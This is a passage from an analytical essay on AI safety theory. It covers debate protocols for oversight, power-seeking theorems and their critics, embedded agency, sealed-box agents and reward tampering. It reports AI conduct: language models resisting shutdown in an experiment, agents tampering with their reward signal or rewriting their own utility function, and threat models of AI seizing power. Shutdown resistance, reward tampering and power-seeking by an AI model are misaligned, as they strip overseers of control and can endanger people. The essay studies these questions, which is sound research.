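The larger difficulty is that somebody has to write out the full argument in steps that a human could judge. The essay *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. An AI system may have learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in far fewer steps than any version a person could follow. If it needs 1,000 steps, and each takes another 1,000 to spell out for a human, the full transcript has a million steps. The total falls to 2,000 if Alice writes only her own 1,000 steps and just one, chosen by Bob, is spelled out, but this requires Bob to know which step is wrong. If he knows only that one of them is wrong, he has to expand them all, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

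### Putting probabilities on the subclaims

*Prover-estimator debate*, first proposed in 2025, changes Bob's task. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and Bob estimates the probability that each is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim until it reaches something a human can judge. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

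Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one at random and says that Bob's figure is too low, then nine times in ten she is right and gains 0.1, and one time in ten she is wrong and loses 0.9, so on average she gains nothing. Bob no longer has to find the flaw, because Alice has to find a mistake in his probabilities.

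This creates a problem for an honest Alice. Suppose her argument has 60 steps, all true and all necessary. A dishonest Bob can claim that each has a 1% chance of being false, and that no two would ever be false together. His claims imply a 60% chance that her conclusion is false, but whichever step she challenges, his estimate for that step is off by only one percentage point.

The theorem excludes such cases with an assumption called *ρ-stability*. A step is ρ-stable if, for every ε above zero, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being answered wrongly, however the errors are correlated. This has to hold at every point the debate might visit. The 60-step argument has ρ = 60. By contrast, suppose the claim is that most of 60 studies support a drug, and 40 of them do. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong to destroy the majority,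 so ρ = 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 4%, even if the errors tend to occur together.

An earlier preprint's main theorem was wrong because it defined stability with conditional probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is wrong given the answers to others. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error. Mistakes in the theorem itself are rare in this literature. The corrected definition limits only each subclaim's own probability of error, so it covers a Bob who makes several subclaims fail together.

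Stability also affects how many debates training requires. With ten subclaims in each of five rounds, picking subclaims at random finds a single hidden flaw in about one of every 100,000 debates. If ρ is 4, the prover-estimator method needs on the order of 1,000 debates to give a useful training signal.

A dishonest Alice cannot win with an unstable argument, because Bob can stop her with only moderately more computing power than she uses. But an honest Alice who has only an unstable argument also loses, so the protocol will reject some true claims even when both debaters know they are true.

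### Are real arguments stable?

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small where people weigh many pieces of uncertain evidence, as in empirical science and law. They expect mathematical proofs to be unstable, and suggest giving those to a proof checker. They give reasons for this division but no measurements. They list when stability can be achieved as an open question, both in theory and in messy real debates.

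The human debates give some reason for doubt. The honest physics arguments were long and depended on nearly every step, and Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions could not be justified by arguments small or robust enough to verify. The debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence, but they were not trying to meet a stability condition, since nobody had written one down yet.

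The theorem's bound on Bob's computation also creates a difficulty for the example of the studies, because it contains the factor 2^(3*q), where *q* is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion at ten subclaims, and at 60 it makes the computation infeasible. The studies would have to be grouped into smaller rounds, each of which would have to be stable, and the calculation for the whole majority does not establish that.

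The theorem also leaves open whether training can find a good strategy for Bob. The proof shows that such a strategy exists and takes little computing power to run, but it constructs the strategy using the correct answers, which are available only with exponential computing power. Training has to find the strategy without those answers, and Ngo's doubts about convergence results for neural networks apply here as well. Experiments in which language models debate and judge have shown some positive signs on standard datasets, but they are weak evidence about obfuscation unless the dishonest debater has learned to obfuscate.

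### Two results from 2026

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) ask how much of a debate the judge has to read. They prove that if a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, log₂ *s* + 3 bits are enough, or about 23 bits for a million gates. One debater, Alice, states the value of every gate. The other, Bob, gives the number of a faulty one, and the judge reads that number and checks the gate against its two inputs. They extend this result to essentially everything that debate can decide efficiently, and conclude that effective oversight may need very little human judgment even on complex tasks. But their model still gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so the result measures the judge's effort only when the debaters have no trouble finding the flaw.

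Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object to two other assumptions, that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful. They remove the second debater, so a single untrusted system must prove its answer to a checker who consults human judgment only a few times. This is impossible for computations in general, so in one of their two settings they require the computation to be *robust*, meaning its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The checker can then rely on spot checks. If more than 1% of the answers are false, 300 random checks will find at least one false answer more than 95% of the time.

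Robustness is close to stability. It also resembles Barnes and Christiano's earlier condition that an argument be correct unless it has many flaws. Chen and colleagues consider it natural, since people make mistakes and an answer that depends on a few of their judgments isn't very meaningful. They suggest that many tasks could be made robust by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. That protects against scattered mistakes, but it does not make a long chain of necessary steps robust in their sense. If an argument has 1,000 such steps and five people judge each one, three changed answers on the same step can still overturn the conclusion. The argument therefore tolerates only two changed answers out of 5,000, or 0.04%, and the checker would need on the order of 2,500 spot checks, more than the number of steps.

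## What does a result about most reward functions say about one agent?

The repairs to debate narrowed the theorem to stable arguments or robust computations. The power-seeking theorems instead count over every way of assigning rewards to states. The versions based on retargetability drop the assumption that the agent is optimal, but they still count over many possible goals, which doesn't establish how a particular AI system will behave given the goals it has.

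Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- Most reward functions favor staying on.
- An agent with a randomly drawn reward function would probably stay on.
- The agent that training produces will probably stay on.

The claim about most reward functions is pure mathematics. Applying it to a randomly drawn agent assumes that every rearrangement of the rewards is equally likely and that the agent acts on its reward function. When an agent could end up in Off, Left or Right, staying on was best in four of the six rearrangements, so a randomly drawn agent stays on two times in three. Predicting what a trained agent will do also assumes that training picks goals roughly as a random draw would. If each of the two rearrangements favoring Off were instead 20 times as likely to come out of training as each of the other four, the agent would shut down in 40 cases out of 44, or about 91%, even though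 staying on is still best in four of the six rearrangements.

If an agent has a thousand other end states to choose from, training has to favor shutdown by a factor of a thousand to make the agent as likely to choose it as not. But machine learning can be far more selective than that. For example, many functions fit the same set of labeled digit images, and together they label ten new images in all ten billion possible ways. Only one of those labelings is correct, so picking one at random would almost never succeed, while a network that is 99% accurate gets all ten images right about 90% of the time. A count is therefore a poor guide to what training selects, though this example doesn't show that training would select for accepting shutdown.

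### Dreamland

The count also depends on how the modeler divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with a thought experiment that replaces the theorems' single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states in which the agent can move between any two states but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the futures available elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

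The same thing happens in the small example. Suppose Off is split into four end states, in which the agent counts sheep, goats, cows or horses forever, while Left and Right stay as they were. Each of the six end states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is now best in four cases in six instead of two in six. The agent is just as harmless in any of the four states as it was in Off.

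Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two unattractive answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily fix the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that any sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are very similar and would value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply but points out that defenders who give it must abandon the counting. If four kinds of idling should count as one, the result depends on which differences agents care about, and the theorem was supposed to hold even if we don't know that.

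A defender could still say that running a factory and running a laboratory differ in ways that matter to many goals, while counting sheep and counting goats do not. That is plausible, but it is a judgment about what goals AI systems are likely to have and needs its own evidence. The principle of indifference in probability theory, which gives equal probability to possibilities we have no reason to distinguish, has a similar problem. It gives red a probability of 1/2 if we divide the possible colors of a ball into red and not red, but 1/3 if we divide them into red, blue and green. Krakovna and Kramar's bound of *n*/(*n* + 1) also depends on how we divide the possibilities, since it compares *n* states that the agent can revisit with one shutdown state.

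### What rearranged values say about behavior

Thorstad also argues that even a correct count would be weak evidence of how an agent will behave. For example, an agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut down. It would stay on under most rearrangements of those numbers, but it acts on the values it has.

The rearrangements would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them, for instance through slightly different training. Thorstad doubts that this is generally true. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, the share of rearrangements that give a crime the highest value rises from half to three quarters. He is no more likely to commit a crime, because his values were not assigned at random.

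Thorstad also claims that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. The example doesn't establish this, because it assumes someone with a decent upbringing, and whether training resembles such an upbringing is disputed. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so it can't settle the dispute. As evidence of moral understanding, Thorstad reports that GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would infect every living human with tumors to speed up cancer research. The refusal shows that GPT-4o can recognize the acceptable answer, but it is weaker evidence of what GPT-4o would do.

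Thorstad (2024) objected, in an earlier version of *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers. People will use some judgment when they choose a reward function, and a result about all reward functions shows at most that they should use it. Choosing well may be very hard, but he thinks that claim needs a separate argument. The theorems do support the modest lesson that designers who ignore shutdown shouldn't expect agents to accept it by default.

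### Is training a random draw?

Krakovna and Kramar tried to connect the count to trained agents by assuming that all goals that fit the training data are equally likely to result from training. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls this assumption Equiprobable Training-Consistent Reward and rejects it. He imagines someone who has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes and who comes across an unattended pet albino snake for the first time. This person will almost certainly walk away. Under the assumption, however, experience with other animals makes no difference in an unfamiliar situation. A goal that favors stealing the snake is as likely as one that favors leaving it, and the chance of walking away falls further with each new option, such as using the snake to scare children.

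Thorstad replies that trained systems learn general features, such as what theft is, and apply them to new cases, though not perfectly. Krakovna and Kramar's own example supports him on this point. The CoinRun agent that ignored the moved coin was following a regular feature of its training levels, which is evidence against the idea that training picks at random among compatible goals. But the agent had learned the wrong feature, so the example is also evidence against assuming that an agent will generalize as its designers hope.

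Experiments can test what trained systems do without counting reward functions. Thorstad discusses one by Schlatter and colleagues (2026), who gave 13 language models a list of math problems. The models had to run a command to get each new problem, and partway through they learned that running it again would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions. Three models released in 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt put the shutdown instruction above all others, Grok 4 resisted 2% of the time. In a follow-up, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to shut down and, separately, by explaining why.

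Thorstad considers this weak evidence that AI systems would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. It comes from a single task with no significant harm at stake, and most of the stubborn resistance came from one model. The results are also a problem for arguments that rely on counting reward functions. The models had the same options with and without the extra sentence, so a count over those options is the same in both conditions, yet GPT-5's behavior changed completely. If the sentence changed the model's goal, then predicting the behavior requires knowing which goal a sentence produces, and the count doesn't show that.

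### What follows if desires really are random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument and asks how much we could predict from it. He imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent whose desires are unknown. He gives each way the world might turn out a number for how much Sia would like it, drawing the numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. He then asks which actions would be rational for her.

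Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what the agent would pursue. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, we can't conclude that Sia will pursue more resources just because she would benefit from them.

With random desires and only two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever they are. Gallow finds that with three or more options, there is a bias toward acts that leave less to chance, if the values Sia assigns to outcomes follow a normal distribution. The expected value of a gamble is an average over several outcomes, which pulls it toward the middle, so a certain outcome is more often the best option and more often the worst. For example, if one act has a certain result and two others each lead to a coin toss between two results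 of their own, the certain act is best about 37% of the time and each of the others about 32%.

A bias toward keeping options open can be much larger. Suppose Sia is offered one of ten prizes each day, and the game ends when she takes one. She takes the first prize immediately only if she likes it better than all the others, which happens one time in ten. This is the same count as in the power-seeking theorems, with the first prize in place of shutdown. Gallow also finds a bias toward preserving desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that commits her to one particular prize. She should keep them two times in three, provided that all the numbers come from the same distribution.

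None of this amounts to a general drive for survival, resources or power. In Gallow's example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, and she gets the same choice each time she survives. Roulette leads to more choices, so the bias favors playing it, especially if she commits to a complete plan at the start. Gallow also warns against treating "more likely" as "likely". A person who is asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is still unlikely to say either.

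In an online discussion of a draft, a reader argued that most random utility functions would make it valuable to gain control early. Gallow replied that two biases work against each other in such a case, because more plans begin by seeking power but those plans leave more to chance. He said he had no idea which bias would be stronger, and he invited anyone who disliked his distribution over desires to propose a better one. That is hard to do without knowing how an AI system would get its desires, and random sampling was a way to avoid needing that knowledge.

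### Agents that could gain almost total power

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is partly right. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, he defines a random agent as an expected utility maximizer whose utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, leaves every range of utility functions possible, and gives no probability to complete indifference. Unlike Gallow, he doesn't require the values of different outcomes to be independent.

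He measures power by the *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If it also lets the agent improve on the weaker position's lotteries in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, a random agent chooses it with probability 1. The proof takes the best lottery available in the weaker position and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The stronger position also offers this improved lottery, so it has a higher value than the weaker position unless the utility function gives every outcome the same value.

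Few real choices are like that, because gaining one ability usually means giving up another. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise any one of them to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each. Which position is more powerful depends on how many of the outcomes the agent likes. An agent that likes all but one does better in the first position, because it can rule out the outcome it dislikes, which would still have a 1/6 chance in the second. An agent that likes only one does better in the second, where it has a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3.

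This problem largely disappears when an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. An agent that maximizes expected utility can't be in a better position than that, whatever its utility function, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. This result doesn't depend on what most goals favor or on how training selects a goal, so it is the strongest form of the convergence thesis among these results.

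Whether an agent should seek power still depends on what it stands to lose and how likely it is to succeed. Suppose a successful bid for absolute power brings the agent's best outcome, worth 1, and a failed bid brings its worst, worth 0. If its prospects without a bid are worth 0.9, it should try only when success is more than 90% likely. If they are worth 0.2, anything above 20% is enough. Tarsney thinks convergence may predict little in a world like ours, where seeking power is very risky and even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power. He also acknowledges that an agent might be averse to seeking power as such, and says he has given no reason to think that real AI systems will have random goals.

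Power in Tarsney's sense doesn't always come at someone else's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would go along with whatever any of the others suggested, every one of them has absolute power over the toppings. Thorstad similarly notes that, under Turner and colleagues' definition, an agent seeking power might only want to be better placed to save the whales. Power becomes a threat to people when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, so Tarsney thinks power is at least partly a matter of rivalry.

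### Other results that cover too much

A similar gap appears in the coherence argument, which is that we should expect advanced AI systems to pursue goals because any agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation. Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), pointed out that every possible behavior maximizes some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximizes a function that assigns 1 to histories in which it twitches exactly as it does and 0 to all others. Saying that an agent maximizes a utility function therefore rules out no behavior unless we limit which utility functions count. Anyone who expects AI systems to pursue goals in the outside world needs a further reason, such as that companies will pay for systems that carry out plans.

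Elliott Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), disputed the earlier step about exploitation. Suppose an agent prefers *A*+ to *A* but doesn't rank *B* above, below or equal to either of them. Somebody might get it to trade *A*+ for *B* and then *B* for *A*, which leaves it worse off. Thornley's agent avoids this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down, so it refuses *A* after giving up *A*+. This directly challenges Wentworth's claim that the argument survives without completeness. Tarsney is also skeptical that exploitation would turn every well-optimized agent into an expected utility maximizer.

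A similar problem arises in learning what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), treat behavior as the product of a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Someone who loses at chess may be a bad player trying to win or a good player trying to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that behavior alone can't identify the right combination, and that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem, because some absurd combinations are about as simple as any. The proof allows every possible planner, whereas people interpreting one another rule out most of them by assuming something about how humans make mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that such assumptions would help, but argue that they have to come from somewhere other than the observed behavior.

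Skalse and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), ask when it is safe to optimize a proxy in place of the true reward. They call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. For this to hold across all policies, including those that choose actions at random, the two rewards must rank policies identically or one must be trivial, meaning it values every policy equally. Suppose the true reward gives one point each for a clean kitchen and a clean attic, and the proxy counts only the kitchen. A robot that cleans each room 90% of the time can raise its proxy score from 0.9 to 1 by always cleaning the kitchen and never the attic, but its true score then falls from 1.8 to 1. If the robot can only clean nothing, the kitchen, or both rooms, no such change exists and the proxy is unhackable. The impossibility depends on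 the range of policies, so in practice it matters which policies training can reach.

*Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2021) argues that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether running it would harm people. The proof uses a program that runs another program and causes harm only if that program finishes. A perfect harm checker could then determine whether any program ever finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. The usual reply is that designers don't have to judge arbitrary programs, because they choose which ones to build. A program with a fixed limit on its number of steps always finishes, and an engineer can refuse to run anything that comes without a proof of safety. The theorem doesn't rule out that policy, but the policy is useful only if people can write such proofs for the systems they want. For a large neural network that does a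 fixed amount of computation per answer, the difficulty is defining harm precisely and analyzing billions of parameters, and undecidability has little to do with either.

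## What if the agent is part of the world it acts on?

In the model, the lawnmower could end up in the ditch, but no route could damage its computer or change what it counted as reward. The model separated the mower from the garden with an *agent boundary*, which only actions, observations and rewards could cross. Real AI systems run on computers in the same world they act on, so a real system might be able to damage its own computer or change what it counts as reward.

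### A planner outside the world

AIXI, a mathematical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, has an especially strict boundary. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and plans for all of them at once. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use it as their main example of an agent that stands outside its world. Slightly abbreviated, its rule for choosing the action *a*ₖ at step *k* is

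*a*ₖ = arg max Σ … max Σ [(*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ) × Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*))].

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program *q* that, given AIXI's actions as input, outputs a particular sequence of observations and rewards. A program that is ℓ(*q*) bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), so a 10-bit program counts four times as much as a 12-bit one. These weights are AIXI's prior, which causes separate problems. The round brackets contain the rewards from now until the final step *m*. Each of the other sums covers what AIXI might observe at one step, and each "max" picks the best action at that step.

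The program *q* takes only actions as input and outputs only observations and rewards. It can describe a world in which somebody smashes a computer, but not one in which this stops AIXI from choosing its next action, because the formula defines an action for every step up to *m* whatever *q* does. AIXI couldn't exist in any of the worlds it considers, since they are all computable and AIXI is not.

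The boundary between agent and environment does not make AIXI safe. Its reward always arrives through the same channel, but events in the environment determine how much reward it receives. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) predicts that AIXI would eventually seek power over the world to control its own reward.

### What breaks for an agent made of parts

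Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can ignore the brain doing the thinking. An *embedded agent*, by contrast, is part of its environment. It has no well-defined input and output channels, and it is too small to store an accurate, detailed model of the world that contains it. It can think about itself and alter itself. It is made of the same kind of parts as everything else, and those parts can work against one another.

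Even choosing an action becomes hard to define. AIXI compares what would happen under each action. But an embedded agent's action is itself a fact about the world, and an agent that understands itself well may be able to predict it. Suppose the agent is certain that it won't take action *A*. The probability of an outcome *B* given *A* is the probability of both divided by the probability of *A*. That is 0/0, which is undefined.

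Agents that reason by proof have a stranger problem, which is that they can prove a true statement that leads them to choose the worse option. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and receives whatever it takes. It searches for a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the 5 I get *x*, and if I take the 10 I get *y*". If it finds one with *x* greater than *y*, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let *P* be the statement "if I take the 5 I get 5, and if I take the 10 I get 0". If *P* had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. Both halves of *P* would then be true, the first because the agent gets the 5 it takes, and the second because in logic an "if" statement whose condition is false counts as true. So a proof of *P* would make *P* true, and the agent can prove this about itself. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is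 true" can also prove *P*. A proof of *P* therefore exists, and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

The example shows that a definition of "the best action" that works for an agent outside the world can give absurd results for an agent inside it. Theorems about optimal agents rely on such a definition. The example doesn't imply that a trained AI system would fail to take the $10, and people have no trouble taking it.

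### The agent in the sealed room

Cohen and colleagues try to build a physical boundary between the agent and the outside world. Their agent, Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types back observations and rewards. BoMAI works in episodes and maximizes only the reward in the current one. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero for the remaining steps. Its messages can affect the outside world only after the episode's rewards are settled, so gaining power over that world can't increase them.

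That argument covers what is useful to BoMAI, but BoMAI acts on what it believes is useful. It might believe that its reward is the number the operator types, or that its reward is the number in the computer's memory, which somebody could alter after the operator leaves. If nobody has tampered with the memory, both hypotheses fit its experience perfectly. Under the second, it could gain by tricking the operator into starting something outside the room that later changes the memory.

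Cohen and colleagues address this through BoMAI's prior. Each hypothesis has a limited working memory of ℓ cells for predicting events during an episode, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is between 0 and 1. Its memory is unlimited between episodes. A hypothesis in which an episode's reward depends on later events outside has to simulate those events before the episode ends, which should take extra cells. If β is 1/2 and this tampering hypothesis needs 20 more cells than a rival, it starts out about a million times less likely, and evidence that fits both equally well doesn't change that ratio.

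The theorem is that as β approaches 0, so does the probability that BoMAI keeps returning to hypotheses that give it a reason to influence the outside world. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually collects at least as much reward per episode as a human mentor would. Both theorems require the true environment to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, which makes the algorithm far from practical to run.

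The safety theorem also assumes that every sufficiently accurate hypothesis of the dangerous kind needs more memory than the true one. As evidence, Cohen and colleagues report that among the better agents on a public leaderboard for reinforcement learning, those built for larger environments used more memory. They call this a proof of concept, but it does not show that a hypothesis about tampering needs more memory than one about typing.

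BoMAI's guarantee also depends on the assumption, "like all results in computer science", that nobody has tampered with the computer. That assumption is harmless for a sorting algorithm but much less safe for BoMAI, because the agent might want to arrange such tampering. The guarantee also holds only in the limit. For the time before that, there is an informal argument that BoMAI should learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

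Even if the room is perfectly sealed, the operator is still inside it with BoMAI, which has an incentive to give convincing answers whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can safely work on this problem by trial and error, since the agent has no use for power outside the room.

### Would an advanced agent take over its own reward?

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that without a sealed room, the ambiguity about where reward comes from becomes the main danger. They wrote in The Conversation that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival.

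Michael Cohen describes a thought experiment in the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that accurately measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer passes the number to an agent as its reward. The agent's experience fits both the hypothesis that reward depends on the number on the box and the hypothesis that it depends on the number the camera sees. The agent could test which is right by holding a card marked "1" in front of the lens. If the second hypothesis is right, the agent gets the maximum reward for as long as nobody removes the card.

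The argument needs six assumptions, which Cohen restates and defends in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plain words, they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent thinks of hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning, and probably acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the hypothesis that its reward is the physical signal.
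4. An experiment that separates the two hypotheses is possible, and costs little under either.
5. If people can't conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough possible actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win.

Turner's view that trained agents don't generally pursue reward challenges the first assumption, and with it the whole argument. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must work out what produces reward in each game and then do that. He argues that an agent that learned this strategy would find that it works elsewhere too. The example shows that a capable agent must be able to track reward. But a player can use the score to learn what a game is about without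 wanting to hack the scoreboard, and the argument works only if the agent wants the score itself.

Cohen acknowledges that some agents would violate the other assumptions. An agent that has only seen chessboards is probably strongly biased toward the hypothesis that reward comes from winning at chess, because a world containing a computer and a memory cell takes much longer to describe. That violates the third assumption. He expects such agents to be rare among powerful systems, since most valuable work involves the real world. An agent that cares only about the near future may decide the experiment isn't worthwhile, and one that has stopped learning can't carry it out, so neither satisfies the fourth. BoMAI is designed to violate the fifth, because a sealed room might support a theoretical argument that interference is impossible.

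The second assumption might fail for an agent that has to stay close to a model of human behavior, as current language models do during reinforcement learning. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) argues that this constraint is not a reliable safeguard for advanced agents. In an unfamiliar situation, a model that is uncertain what a person would do has to assign some probability to many actions. The agent can then choose a harmful action that the model rates as plausible.

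*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) proposes design principles meant to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Cohen objects that the paper's remedy for tampering with the inputs to a reward function works only if the agent already knows its environment, so designers would have to write a perfect model of the world by hand.

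He gives a 10% chance, which he calls optimistic, that at least one assumption fails for every dangerously advanced agent built by people who take no care to avoid the assumptions. This has to hold for every such agent because a single exception could be enough for a catastrophe. The figure also takes for granted that the six assumptions together lead to human extinction. The first five support the claim that an agent would interfere with its reward. The sixth implies that it would win a conflict with people, but not that there would be one. A conflict also requires that the agent gain enough from extra security or resources to make people an obstacle. This is plausible for an agent that wants to protect its reward for a very long time, but it is a further claim about what the agent values.

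### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can access the computer it runs on could also change its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. It then has a perfect score without playing chess.

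The agent would use the bug if it judges the future by how satisfied its future self will be, but not if it judges by how much chess that self will win. Everitt and colleagues model this by letting every action include a choice of the agent's next policy or utility function. They conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its modifications and judges them by its current utility function. Every optimal policy for such an agent leaves it essentially unchanged. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal policy does.

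The conclusion depends on perfect optimization. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, consider an agent that may choose options slightly worse than the best, by at most ε. With discount factor γ and at most one unit of utility per step, they find that after *t* steps of possible self-modification its worst-case loss is

min(ε/γ^(*t*−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

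The second term is all the value the agent could still have obtained. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, the bound is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.5 at step 500, and the full 100 by about step 920. The bound grows because the agent discounts the future. Losing everything from step 920 onward reduces the value calculated at the first step by less than 0.01, so the agent may accept a modification that causes this loss. Without self-modification, it would reach step 920 and judge its options from there. Heavier discounting makes the decline faster. With γ at 0.9, the bound reaches total loss by step 67.

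In Solow's terms, perfect optimization is a crucial assumption, because even a tiny departure from it can reverse the conclusion given enough time. If the agent instead optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, model of the environment or discount factor, self-modification does not make the worst case worse, and the loss does not grow over time. Tětek and colleagues therefore think self-modification is less dangerous for such agents. These agents may still do very badly. If their predictions can be off by 1% at each step, the formula gives a worst-case loss of 99.5 out of 100 when γ is 0.99, with or without self-modification.

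These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this way. They assume that the agent can modify itself in any way at any time, that it can make large errors as easily as small ones within the limit ε, and that no human steps in to correct it. Both papers also keep the agent mostly separate from its environment. The agent modifies itself through special actions that have no direct effect on its surroundings, and its surroundings never modify it. In the real world, a robot might damage its computer by driving into a rock, and Tětek and colleagues note that without a clear line between agent and environment it may be impossible to define self-modification.

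### Putting the agent inside the model

Hutter and others have since tried to adapt AIXI to an agent that is part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) replaces AIXI's environments with *universes*, each of which describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, and gives simpler universes a higher prior probability. What it learns about itself can then be evidence about its surroundings, including similar agents.

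This changes what the agent should do in some situations. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent outside the world treats its copy's choice as fixed and refuses, since refusing gets it 5 instead of 3 if the copy cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the copy refuses. The embedded agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence. The agent also has to stay somewhat uncertain about what it will do, or the division by zero happens again.

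The agent's predictions can become reliable only if the true universe is among its hypotheses. This condition is harder to satisfy than it was for AIXI, because the true universe now contains the agent, and perhaps other agents that are trying to predict it. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle answers at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. An agent with such an oracle can reason about a world that contains agents like itself.

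This removes part of AIXI's boundary, since a universe can in principle include a blow to the agent's computer that changes its later actions. Much of the idealization remains. No physical computer can run a reflective oracle exactly, and an agent that considers every computable universe doesn't face the embedded agent's problem of being smaller than its world. Actions and observations still alternate, so the framework assumes the channels that Demski and Garrabrant said an embedded agent lacks.

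## What if the prior is wrong?

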